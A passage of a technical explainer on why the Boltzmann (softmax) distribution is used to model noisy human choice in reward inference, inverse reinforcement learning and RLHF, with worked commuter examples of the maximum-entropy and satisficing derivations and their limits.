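# Why model human choice with the Boltzmann distribution? The maximum-entropy and satisficing arguments and their critics

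## What the Boltzmann model says and where it is used

The Boltzmann model is a formula for predicting which of several options a person will choose. It gives every option some chance of being chosen and better options a larger chance, using an exponential function to set the proportions. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use it in reverse, to infer what people want from what they choose. Its other names include softmax, Boltzmann rationality and noisy rationality. Choice is called noisy when people often, but not always, pick the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the Boltzmann model as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values.

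### The formula

Suppose a person chooses one option from a set, and each option c has a reward r(c). The model gives that option the probability

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The reward is a number for how good an option is by the person's own aims, whatever those are; it need not be money or anything else an outsider could measure. The option set is the list of options that the modeller assumes the person chose from. The rationality coefficient β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly choice follows reward.

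Take a commuter with three routes to work, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Let β be 0.834, an odd-looking value that makes the average reward of the chosen route come to 1.5. The three exponentials are then about 5.30, 2.30 and 1, which add up to 8.60, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. So the commuter takes the best route on about six mornings in ten and the worst on a little more than one in nine. Other values of β give a very different commuter:

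| β | Route A (reward 2) | Route B (reward 1) | Route C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum and leaves the odds between them, exp(β(r(A) − r(B))). At β = 0 the odds are 1 whatever the rewards, so both options are equally likely. As β grows, the odds in favour of the best option grow without bound, and in the limit the commuter always takes A. At any finite β, every option keeps some probability. The formula also implies that each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by the same factor, 2.30 in the example, whether the reward rises from 0 to 1 or from 101 to 102.

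The formula has two properties that limit what anyone can learn from choices. First, adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because the extra factor exp(100β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum. Second, choices alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from β. If the rewards double to 4, 2 and 0 and β halves to 0.417, every probability stays the same. As Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, choice data identify only the product of the two, so a claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes a unit for reward. We therefore can't learn anything about the commuter from the figure 0.834 alone.

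Many researchers set β to 1 and let the learned rewards absorb the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which estimating β improved reward learning. But the estimate had to be calibrated on choices for which the experimenters already knew the reward, and most tasks have no such choices.

### Why reward inference needs a choice model

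An observer who wants to know what the commuter cares about can see the routes taken but not the rewards. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating beliefs on evidence, connects the two:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward).

The last term is how plausible a reward looked beforehand. The middle term is the choice model, which describes how reward leads to choice. The observer has to assume one before inferring the reward, since the record of choices does not contain it. A commuter who takes route A every day may like it and be good at getting what they want, or may hate it and be reliably bad at getting what they want. Both explanations fit the data, though the second sounds absurd. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot separate sensible accounts of a person's behaviour from ones in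 which the person works against their own preferences.

If the observer assumes perfect choice, a single mistake by the commuter can rule out the true hypothesis. Suppose the observer gives equal prior odds to two hypotheses: the true one, that the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a rival, that they are 1, 2 and 0. One morning the commuter, half asleep, takes B. Under perfect choice, the true hypothesis gave B a probability of zero, so its posterior probability is now zero. It stays there because updating only multiplies it by the likelihood of each new observation. The observer is now certain of the rival. The next morning the commuter takes A, which had probability zero under the rival, so both hypotheses have been ruled out.

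With the Boltzmann model at β = 0.834, the same slip does modest damage. A single choice of B moves the observer from even odds to about 70 per cent confidence in the rival. If the commuter takes A on the other nine mornings out of ten, the odds end at roughly 790 to 1 in favour of the truth.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show the same contrast in general form. As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every other option in the set. A record containing both A and B then forces the two routes to have equal reward, which rules out the true reward. Early methods for learning from demonstrations started from constraints of this kind and added penalties for violating them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that requires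 the expert's demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, but points out that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. Demonstrations also depend on things the expert cared about and the modeller left out, which look like noise to the modeller even when the expert made no mistake.

### Demonstrations, corrections and other behaviour

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In robotics, a demonstration is usually a trajectory, the path that a robot or its arm follows through a task, and under the model, the person chooses it from all the trajectories they could have shown. Bayesian versions apply the update above directly, while others look for the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

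Jeon and colleagues argued that much other human behaviour can be modelled the same way, provided the modeller can specify what else the person could have done and what each of those actions would have meant for the robot. They specify these roughly as follows for several kinds of behaviour.

| What the person does | Option set | Reward of an option |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two trajectories | The two trajectories | That of the trajectory itself |
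| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That of the trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm mid-movement | Every push the person could have given | That of the robot's path after the push has bent it |
| Hits the off switch | Switching off, or doing nothing | That of stopping there, or of carrying on |
| Gives an instruction in words | Everything the person could have said | The average over trajectories that fit the words |

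The person sees the full list of options only in the first row. In the other rows the modeller has to guess the list, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Suppose roadworks have closed route A, so the commuter now chooses between B and C. The probability of B rises from 0.268 to 0.697. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks sees the commuter take B on most mornings and never A, and will conclude that the commuter prefers B to A. The observer infers the wrong reward because they assumed the wrong option set, even though the formula is correct.

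Work from 2026 still relies on the model in these settings. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning require the designer to set β by hand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the same noisily rational model but replaces the single β with a list of them, one for each feature of the task, because a person giving a demonstration may attend closely to one feature and hardly at all to another. It uses one list for a person's first demonstrations and another for those given after the robot has drawn their attention to a neglected feature. The underlying reward is the same for both lists, which gives the β values a common unit, so differences between them can be meaningful even though their absolute size is not.

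### Two options: training language models from preferences

When the set has only two options, the formula depends on a single number, the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the rewards are equal. Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.834, the model predicts that the commuter chooses A over B with probability 0.697 and A over C with probability 0.841.

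The Boltzmann model has also influenced language models mainly through this form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator typically reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices through the logistic curve. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, describes training the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. It calls the Bradley–Terry model "deliberately minimal", with no claim that human values are single numbers or follow a logistic curve. It also advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. That advice follows from the arithmetic above, since comparisons determine the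 scores only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of responses. Many of them still use the Bradley–Terry choice model, as *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) observes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decisions in this kind of training, where β is usually one fixed number for all the feedback. It proposes varying β between comparisons to give less weight to those that a cognitive bias has probably distorted.

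Practitioners have also modified the formula. Under the original model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. At β = 0.834 and a gap of 10, an annotator should prefer the worse response about once in 4,000 comparisons. Real annotators misclick and lose concentration more often than that, and one such mistake on an easy pair can greatly distort the learned rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how Christiano and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by assuming that the annotator follows the model 90 per cent of the time and answers at random otherwise. The probability of a wrong answer then never falls below 5 per cent, however obvious the comparison.

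### Where the formula came from

The two-option case is the oldest part of the model. Fang and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players by their strength, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a rule for any number of options. Decision Science News summarises it as giving each option a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Rodríguez explains that Luce derived the rule by requiring that the odds between two options not depend on what else is available, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model. The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical tool, the multinomial logit. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that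 he had drawn on Luce and on earlier work by Thurstone and Marschak. The multinomial logit describes a person who always picks the option with the highest value, where value is reward plus a random disturbance drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The Nobel Prize profile *Daniel L. McFadden* mentions forecasts of public transport use among its applications. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats Luce's rule and the multinomial logit as the same model. The name Boltzmann comes from physics, where an exponential of the same form gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that this distribution needs no specifically physical justification, because it follows from a general rule for reasoning with incomplete information. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy (the most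 spread out) among those that fit what is known. AI researchers have since used Jaynes's rule to derive the Boltzmann model of choice in at least two ways, one from constraints that observed behaviour implies and one for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a set amount on average.

This history doesn't settle whether the exponential is the right curve for people. The observer in the commuter example needed a model that allowed for mistakes, but many other models do too, so that need alone is not a reason to choose the Boltzmann distribution. For example, a commuter who takes the best route, A, nine mornings in ten and otherwise picks one of the three at random would choose A with probability 0.933 and B and C with probability 0.033 each. Under that model too, no single mistake could rule out the true reward. For pairs of options, Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution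 where Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic.

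## Deriving the model from average features

AI researchers came to this derivation through a practical problem. People who drive well can't say exactly how much a safe following distance should count against a higher speed, so engineers who want a machine to drive have trouble writing the reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning from an expert's driving instead. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as collisions or time spent in the middle lane. The modeller knows the features f but not the weights w:

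r(c) = w·f(c) = w₁f₁(c) + w₂f₂(c) + …

If the reward has this form, a person's average reward depends on their behaviour only through the average value of each feature, known as its feature expectation. A machine whose feature expectations all equal the expert's therefore earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. This let Abbeel and Ng aim to perform as well as the expert without finding out the expert's reward, and they say that their algorithm may never recover it.

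### Many behaviours fit the same averages

A new commuter has four routes, one for each combination of two features: whether the route uses the motorway and whether it crosses a toll bridge. Each feature is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Over many mornings, an observer finds that the commuter uses the motorway 80 per cent of the time and the bridge 40 per cent. How often does the commuter take each route?

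Many different probability distributions over the four routes fit the observed averages exactly. Let t be the probability of the route that uses both the motorway and the bridge. Then the route with only the motorway has probability 0.8 − t, the route with only the bridge 0.4 − t, and the route with neither t − 0.2. Probabilities can't be negative, so t can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. At t = 0.2 the probabilities are 0 (neither), 0.6 (motorway only), 0.2 (bridge only) and 0.2 (both). At t = 0.4 they are 0.2 (neither), 0.4 (motorway only), 0 (bridge only) and 0.4 (both).

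With only four routes, an observer could count how often the commuter takes each one. But a city's road network has so many routes that most never appear in the record, while a few dozen averages are easy to estimate.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks one fitting behaviour by a procedure that has little to do with which is most believable. It builds a collection of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. At each step it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, and adds the best policy for those weights. Once the widest margin is tiny, it mixes the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip and following it throughout. With two features, a mixture of three policies is always enough. Both of the commuter's sets of probabilities are mixtures of this kind, and the first combines three routes in proportions of 60,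 20 and 20 per cent.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued that the problem is ambiguous in two ways. Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. And when the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies reproduce the same averages. Earlier work had offered no way to resolve this ambiguity, so Ziebart and colleagues used Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy.

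### Jaynes's principle

Of all the distributions that fit the known facts, Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle selects the one with the highest entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. For four routes the largest possible value is log 4, or 1.386, but equal probabilities would put the commuter on the motorway only half the time, which contradicts the record. These are the entropies of three distributions that do fit it:

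| Route | Motorway | Bridge | Fit 1 (t = 0.2) | Fit 2 (t = 0.4) | Maximum entropy (t = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Motorway only | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Bridge only | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | | | 0.950 | 1.055 | 1.173 |

Under Fit 1, the commuter always crosses the bridge when they avoid the motorway. Under Fit 2, they never cross the bridge without using the motorway. Either could be true, but the two averages give no evidence for such a link. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, the commuter crosses the bridge 40 per cent of the time whether or not they use the motorway, so the probability of using both is 0.8 × 0.4. Ziebart and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy principle because they wanted a distribution that shows no preference between paths beyond what the feature averages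 require.

Jaynes started from physics problems in which the known fact is typically the average energy of many particles. The Santa Fe Institute Press page *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes how he showed that thermodynamic entropy and Shannon's entropy follow from the same logic.

### The derivation, line by line

The task is to find the distribution p that maximises H(p) subject to two kinds of constraint. The probabilities must add up to one, and the average of each feature must equal its observed value, written f̃ₖ for feature k:

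Σ p(c) = 1 and Σ p(c) fₖ(c) = f̃ₖ for every k.

The standard method is to form a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier. With λ as the multiplier for the first constraint and θₖ as the multiplier for feature k, the Lagrangian is

L = −Σ p(c) log p(c) + λ(Σ p(c) − 1) + Σₖ θₖ(Σ p(c) fₖ(c) − f̃ₖ).

At the maximum, a small change in any one probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each p(c) is zero:

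−log p(c) − 1 + λ + θ·f(c) = 0.

Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = exp(λ − 1) × exp(θ·f(c)).

The first factor is the same for every option. Since the probabilities add up to one, it must equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(c′)) over all the options. So

p(c) = exp(θ·f(c)) / Σ exp(θ·f(c′)).

This is the only maximum, because entropy is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction) and the constraints are linear. The formula contains an exponential because the derivative of −p log p contains log p, and solving for p means undoing the logarithm. A measure of spread with a different derivative would generally lead to a different formula.

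The values of θ come from the observed averages. For the commuter, the odds of using the motorway are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so exp(θ₁) = 4 and θ₁ = 1.39. The odds of crossing the bridge are 0.4 to 0.6, so θ₂ = −0.41. The exponentials for the four routes (neither, motorway only, bridge only, both) are then 1, 4, 0.667 and 2.667. They add up to 8.333, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table: 0.12, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.32. Finding θ is this easy only because every combination of the two features is available. In general, a computer has to search for θ.

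No finite θ can match the averages if matching them requires giving some option zero probability. For example, if the observer had seen the commuter on the motorway every morning, θ₁ would have to be infinite. The derivation therefore works only if the observed behaviour varies or the constraints allow the model to match the averages approximately.

### From multipliers to reward weights

If the reward is r(c) = θ·f(c), the result is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. With another β, the weights shrink or grow to compensate. The weights don't necessarily show that the commuter likes motorways and mildly dislikes the bridge.

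But the derivation doesn't assume that anyone likes or chooses anything, and it would give the same result if the four routes were four kinds of weather. A multiplier measures how fast the highest attainable entropy falls as the corresponding average rises. If the observed motorway average rose from 0.80 to 0.81, that entropy would fall by about 0.014, which is roughly θ₁ times the change of 0.01. The bridge multiplier is negative because the bridge average is below one half, so raising it would allow a more even spread.

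The same calculation works for a loaded die. Suppose we know only that its average roll is 4.5, rather than the usual 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives each face a probability proportional to exp(0.371 × face), so a six comes up about 35 per cent of the time. The coefficient 0.371 is chosen to match the average roll and does not represent a reward for each extra spot.

To read θ as reward weights, the modeller has to assume that the person is pursuing a reward, that the reward is linear in these features, and that the person's choices follow it in the way the formula describes. Ziebart and colleagues made the first two assumptions explicit in 2008 by supposing that the demonstrator tries to optimise a linear reward. The third is the Boltzmann model itself. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) are more guarded in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, where they advise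 reading the utilities in their diagrams as potentials, meaning quantities that shape a probability distribution over decisions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward reading "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the predicted behaviour closely resemble the standard equations for planning with a reward. This resemblance makes the reading natural, but it isn't evidence that any particular person has those weights.

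An analyst could also take the reward as given and constrain its average directly, which produces the formula with β as the multiplier. This satisficing derivation starts from a different claim about the person.

### Fitting the weights is maximum likelihood

One can also assume the Boltzmann model without Jaynes's maximum-entropy argument, write the reward as θ·f, and choose the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model, and it gives exactly the same weights.

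To see why, take the logarithm of the formula and average it over the observed trips. The result is

θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The slope of this expression with respect to θₖ is the observed average of feature k minus the model's predicted average. At the best θ every slope is zero, so the predicted averages equal the observed ones, which is the constraint that the maximum-entropy derivation started from. For the commuter, if the search starts at θ = (0, 0), the model predicts an average of 0.5 for both features. The slopes are then 0.3 and −0.1, so the search raises the motorway weight and lowers the bridge weight until they reach 1.39 and −0.41. The average log-likelihood there is −1.173, the negative of the maximum entropy.

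Ziebart and colleagues used this search. In environments without chance, it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also allowed for error in averages estimated from a finite record. If the observer has watched ten trips, the true motorway average might well be 0.7 or 0.9. Drawing on earlier work by Dudík and Schapire, they noted that allowing each average some slack is equivalent to fitting by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is heavier when the average is less certain. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding features requires few extra demonstrations.

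Because the two methods agree, the derivation doesn't change anyone's estimates, but it does give a reason for choosing the exponential form. Gleave and Toyer prove the equivalence only for rewards that are linear in fixed features. When a neural network computes the reward, as in many modern systems, maximum likelihood still works as a fitting method and performs well in practice, but the argument from matched averages no longer applies.

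### From single choices to whole paths

A commuter's route is a series of turns, and a robot demonstration may contain hundreds of movements. Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole paths. The features of a path are totals, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely.

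This distinguishes their model from earlier Bayesian methods, which applied the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction and scored each turn by the total reward the driver could earn by taking it and driving perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small map with three equally good paths from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads straight to B, while the other soon forks into two. The junction-by-junction model gives both options equal probability at the first junction and again at the fork, so the direct path gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The whole-path model gives each path a third. On the return trip the roads branch in different places, so the junction-by-junction model's probabilities change even though the paths are the same.

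In the junction-by-junction model, the most rewarding path isn't always the most probable, because a path with many junctions loses some probability at each one. The whole-path model avoids this, but it oddly implies that two thirds of drivers take the road that forks, even though it leads to nothing better. Whether drivers do this is an empirical question that the entropy argument can't answer. Both models use the exponential, so a modeller who has chosen the Boltzmann form still has to decide what counts as an option.

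### Why chance breaks the path version

So far, a driver who chooses a path is certain to follow it. When actions have random outcomes, the driver chooses only the actions, and chance determines part of the path.

Ziebart and colleagues handled this in 2008 by multiplying each path's exponential by the probability of the random events along it. They described the result as an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how the approximation can fail, using an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A traveller can take a long, safe road to a goal with a reward of 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster with a reward of −100. The shortcut earns −49.5 on average, so no sensible traveller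 would take it.

If a reward counts fully however late it arrives, the approximate formula gives the safe path a weight of exp(1) × 1 = 2.72. The lucky version of the shortcut has weight exp(1) × 0.5 = 1.36, and the disastrous version has weight exp(−100) × 0.5, which is practically zero. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of two thirds, one third and practically zero. So the model predicts that the traveller takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never meets with disaster, as if they could choose the outcome. Gleave and Toyer note that if later rewards count for sufficiently less than early ones, the model even predicts that the traveller will prefer the shortcut, because it reaches the goal sooner. When a careful person avoids the shortcut, an observer who uses this model to infer rewards has to explain the choice by something other than the risk of disaster.

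Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories directly, without the approximation, leads to a different mistake. Suppose two roads have identical features, but one has a traffic light that is red or green at random. Trajectories along that road come in two equally likely versions, which adds log 2 to the entropy whenever the driver takes it. Total entropy is therefore highest when the driver takes the road with the light two thirds of the time, even though the light's randomness is no evidence about the driver. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as "bonus entropy" from the environment, which pulls the predicted behaviour towards places where a lot happens at random.

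### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repaired the method by changing which uncertainty to maximise. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in the person's actions, given what the person knows at the moment of acting:

H(actions ‖ states) = Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of this quantity and the entropy of the environment's random events. The repair keeps this quantity and drops the environment's entropy. It also stops the model from letting an action depend on random events that haven't happened yet.

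The constraints are still the observed feature averages, and the derivation follows the same steps with a Lagrangian. Because an action now affects later states, setting the derivatives to zero gives a set of linked equations:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q, the value of an action, is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, s′. V is the value of a state. The third equation is the Boltzmann model applied to one decision at a time, with Q in place of the reward. A computer solves the equations backwards, starting from the last decision, which has no later decisions to account for.

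These are the textbook equations for optimal planning, except that V, usually the highest Q available, is here a "soft" maximum that also rises with the number of good options. When two actions are each worth 1, the ordinary value of the state is 1 and the soft value is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. Because of the extra log 2, the repaired model predicts that two thirds of the drivers in the three-path map will head towards the fork, as the path model did. The two models agree whenever the outcomes of actions aren't random.

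In the shortcut example they differ. The shortcut's value is now its true average, −49.5, and the safe road's is 1, so the odds in favour of the safe road are exp(50.5), or close to 10²² to one. In the traffic-light example the two roads have equal value, so the model predicts an even split.

Researchers still use the principle in this form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations in which each member responds to the crowd's behaviour. It selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the experts' long-run feature averages, and describes this choice as the least biased explanation of the data.

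### The first guarantee: equal average reward

Ziebart's thesis claims two benefits for the method. One is Abbeel and Ng's result that, if the true reward is linear in the features, any behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature averages earns the same average reward. Suppose the commuter's true weights are 2 for the motorway and −1 for the bridge. The commuter's average reward is then 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and a machine that follows the maximum-entropy distribution also averages 1.2.

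An approximate match is enough. Abbeel and Ng show that the average rewards differ by no more than the distance between the two sets of averages, provided the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most one. If the true reward is only roughly linear, performance falls short in proportion to the error in the linear approximation.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey illustrated the benefit with a simulated helicopter. They produced five flawed demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. An older method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal by a clear margin, learned a poor controller because no reward made such flawed flying optimal. Maximum causal entropy matched the demonstrations' average features. A controller that then optimised the learned reward did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true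 reward, and often better. The test favoured maximum causal entropy, since the demonstrator really was an optimal controller with random noise.

The guarantee doesn't depend on entropy. Fit 1 and Fit 2 have the same feature averages as the maximum-entropy distribution, so they also earn 1.2. The guarantee fails if the reward depends on combinations of features. If the commuter only cares about a discount for using the motorway and the bridge on the same trip, the average reward is the probability of using both. That is 0.2 under Fit 1, 0.32 under maximum entropy and 0.4 under Fit 2, and the observer can't tell which of these the commuter gets.

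### The second guarantee: the best worst-case prediction

The other benefit does depend on entropy. Suppose a forecaster has to state a probability for each route before the commuter leaves home. The penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the route the commuter takes. This penalty, called the log loss, is small when q is high and infinite when the forecaster had ruled the route out. The forecaster knows only the two feature averages. Which forecast has the smallest average penalty in the worst case?

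The answer is the maximum-entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) set out this result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* and trace it back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. The proof takes two steps.

First, the maximum-entropy forecast has the same average penalty under every distribution that fits the known feature averages. Its penalty for a route c is log Z − θ·f(c), so its average penalty depends only on those averages. For the commuter it is 1.173. Second, every other forecast can do worse. The true distribution might be the maximum-entropy distribution itself, and in that case the best forecast is that same distribution, so any other forecast has an average penalty above 1.173.

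The table compares four forecasts. The hedged one assigns a probability of 0.05 to neither, 0.55 to motorway only, 0.15 to bridge only and 0.25 to both. These probabilities also fit the observed averages.

| Forecast | Penalty if Fit 1 is true | Penalty if maximum entropy is true | Penalty if Fit 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.173 | 1.173 | 1.173 |
| Fit 1 | 0.950 | infinite | infinite |
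| Hedged | 1.015 | 1.242 | 1.393 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

A forecaster who bets on Fit 1 and happens to be right does better than one who uses maximum entropy. The guarantee only protects against being badly wrong, which is more valuable when the forecaster has no other information. If a forecaster knows that commuters generally take the bridge whenever they avoid the motorway, they should use that knowledge.

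Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended the result to sequences of decisions. For a forecaster who knows the probabilities of the environment's random events and predicts each action from what has happened so far, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss. The path-based approximation from 2008 does not have this guarantee when the environment is random.

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they point out that preparing for the worst case has problems of its own. They also prove a more general result, in which each penalty has its own version of entropy and its own best distribution. If the penalty is squared error instead of log loss, the best worst-case forecast for the commuter is 0.15, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.35 for the four routes in the same order. These probabilities also match the observed averages, but they aren't exponential in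 the features. Using the motorway multiplies the probability by three when the commuter avoids the bridge (0.15 to 0.45) and by seven when they cross it (0.05 to 0.35), whereas in the Boltzmann model the factor would be the same in both cases. The exponential form is therefore the cautious choice for someone who measures prediction errors by log loss.

Both guarantees concern behaviour in the setting where the observer watched it, and neither implies that the inferred reward is right. Unknown roadworks can mislead the observer here, as they did with route A. Suppose the commuter loves the bridge and crosses it whenever it is open, but repairs close it on six mornings in ten. The feature averages are 0.8 and 0.4 as before, and the bridge weight comes out at −0.41. The predicted averages are correct, the log loss is no worse than guaranteed, and, if the commuter's reward is linear, a machine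 that reproduced the averages would earn the same average reward. Once the repairs end, the commuter crosses every morning, but the model still predicts a crossing on only four mornings in ten.

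## Deriving the model from a satisficing threshold

The derivation from average features starts from quantities that an observer can measure, such as how often the commuter uses the motorway. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues derive the model instead from a claim about the person, which they take from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they "satisfice", or accept one that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues model this as an average reward that falls short of the best by a set amount, and conclude that satisficing and the Boltzmann model are "in fact equivalent". Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't describe the kind of person Simon had in mind.

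### One β for each shortfall

Let r_max be the best reward in the option set. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person's average reward lies below it by a fixed amount ε, the shortfall:

Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − ε.

They call the right-hand side the satisficing threshold. Many distributions meet this condition, so they apply Jaynes's principle and take the one with the highest entropy. The Lagrangian calculation is the same as for average features, with reward as the only feature and β as its multiplier, and it gives the Boltzmann model.

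The average reward rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is positive unless all the options are equally good. Each shortfall therefore corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

Take the first commuter again, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for routes A, B and C, and let ε be 0.5, so that the average reward is 1.5. If x stands for exp(β), the three exponentials are x², x and 1, and the condition becomes

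(2x² + x) / (x² + x + 1) = 1.5.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = (1 + √13)/2 = 2.303, so β = log 2.303 = 0.834, the value used for the commuter from the start.

Jeon and colleagues list three special cases, shown here with the commuter's numbers added.

| Chooser | Shortfall ε | β | Commuter's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Approaches 0 | Approaches +∞ | 0 (always A) |
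| Random | Best reward minus the plain average of all rewards | 0 | 1 (each route a third of the time) |
| Anti-rational | Approaches ε_max | Approaches −∞ | 2 (always C) |

The appendix mistakenly defines ε_max, the largest possible shortfall, as the worst reward minus the best. This gives −2 for the commuter, but a shortfall can't be negative. The correct value for the table is the best reward minus the worst, which is 2. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

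The link between ε and β depends on the options available. When roadworks close route A, the best remaining reward is 1. If the commuter's shortfall stays at 0.5, their average reward must be 0.5, so they choose B and C equally often and β drops to zero. If β stays at 0.834 instead, the commuter takes B 69.7 per cent of the time and the shortfall shrinks to 0.303. The derivation therefore does not justify the usual practice of holding β fixed from one choice to the next, because a person with a constant shortfall would need a new β whenever the options changed.

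Observers also can't measure the shortfall. They can count motorway trips without knowing what the commuter wants, but calculating an average reward requires knowing the reward they are trying to infer. The derivation therefore supports the exponential shape but provides no practical way to set β.

### Simon's threshold applies to each option

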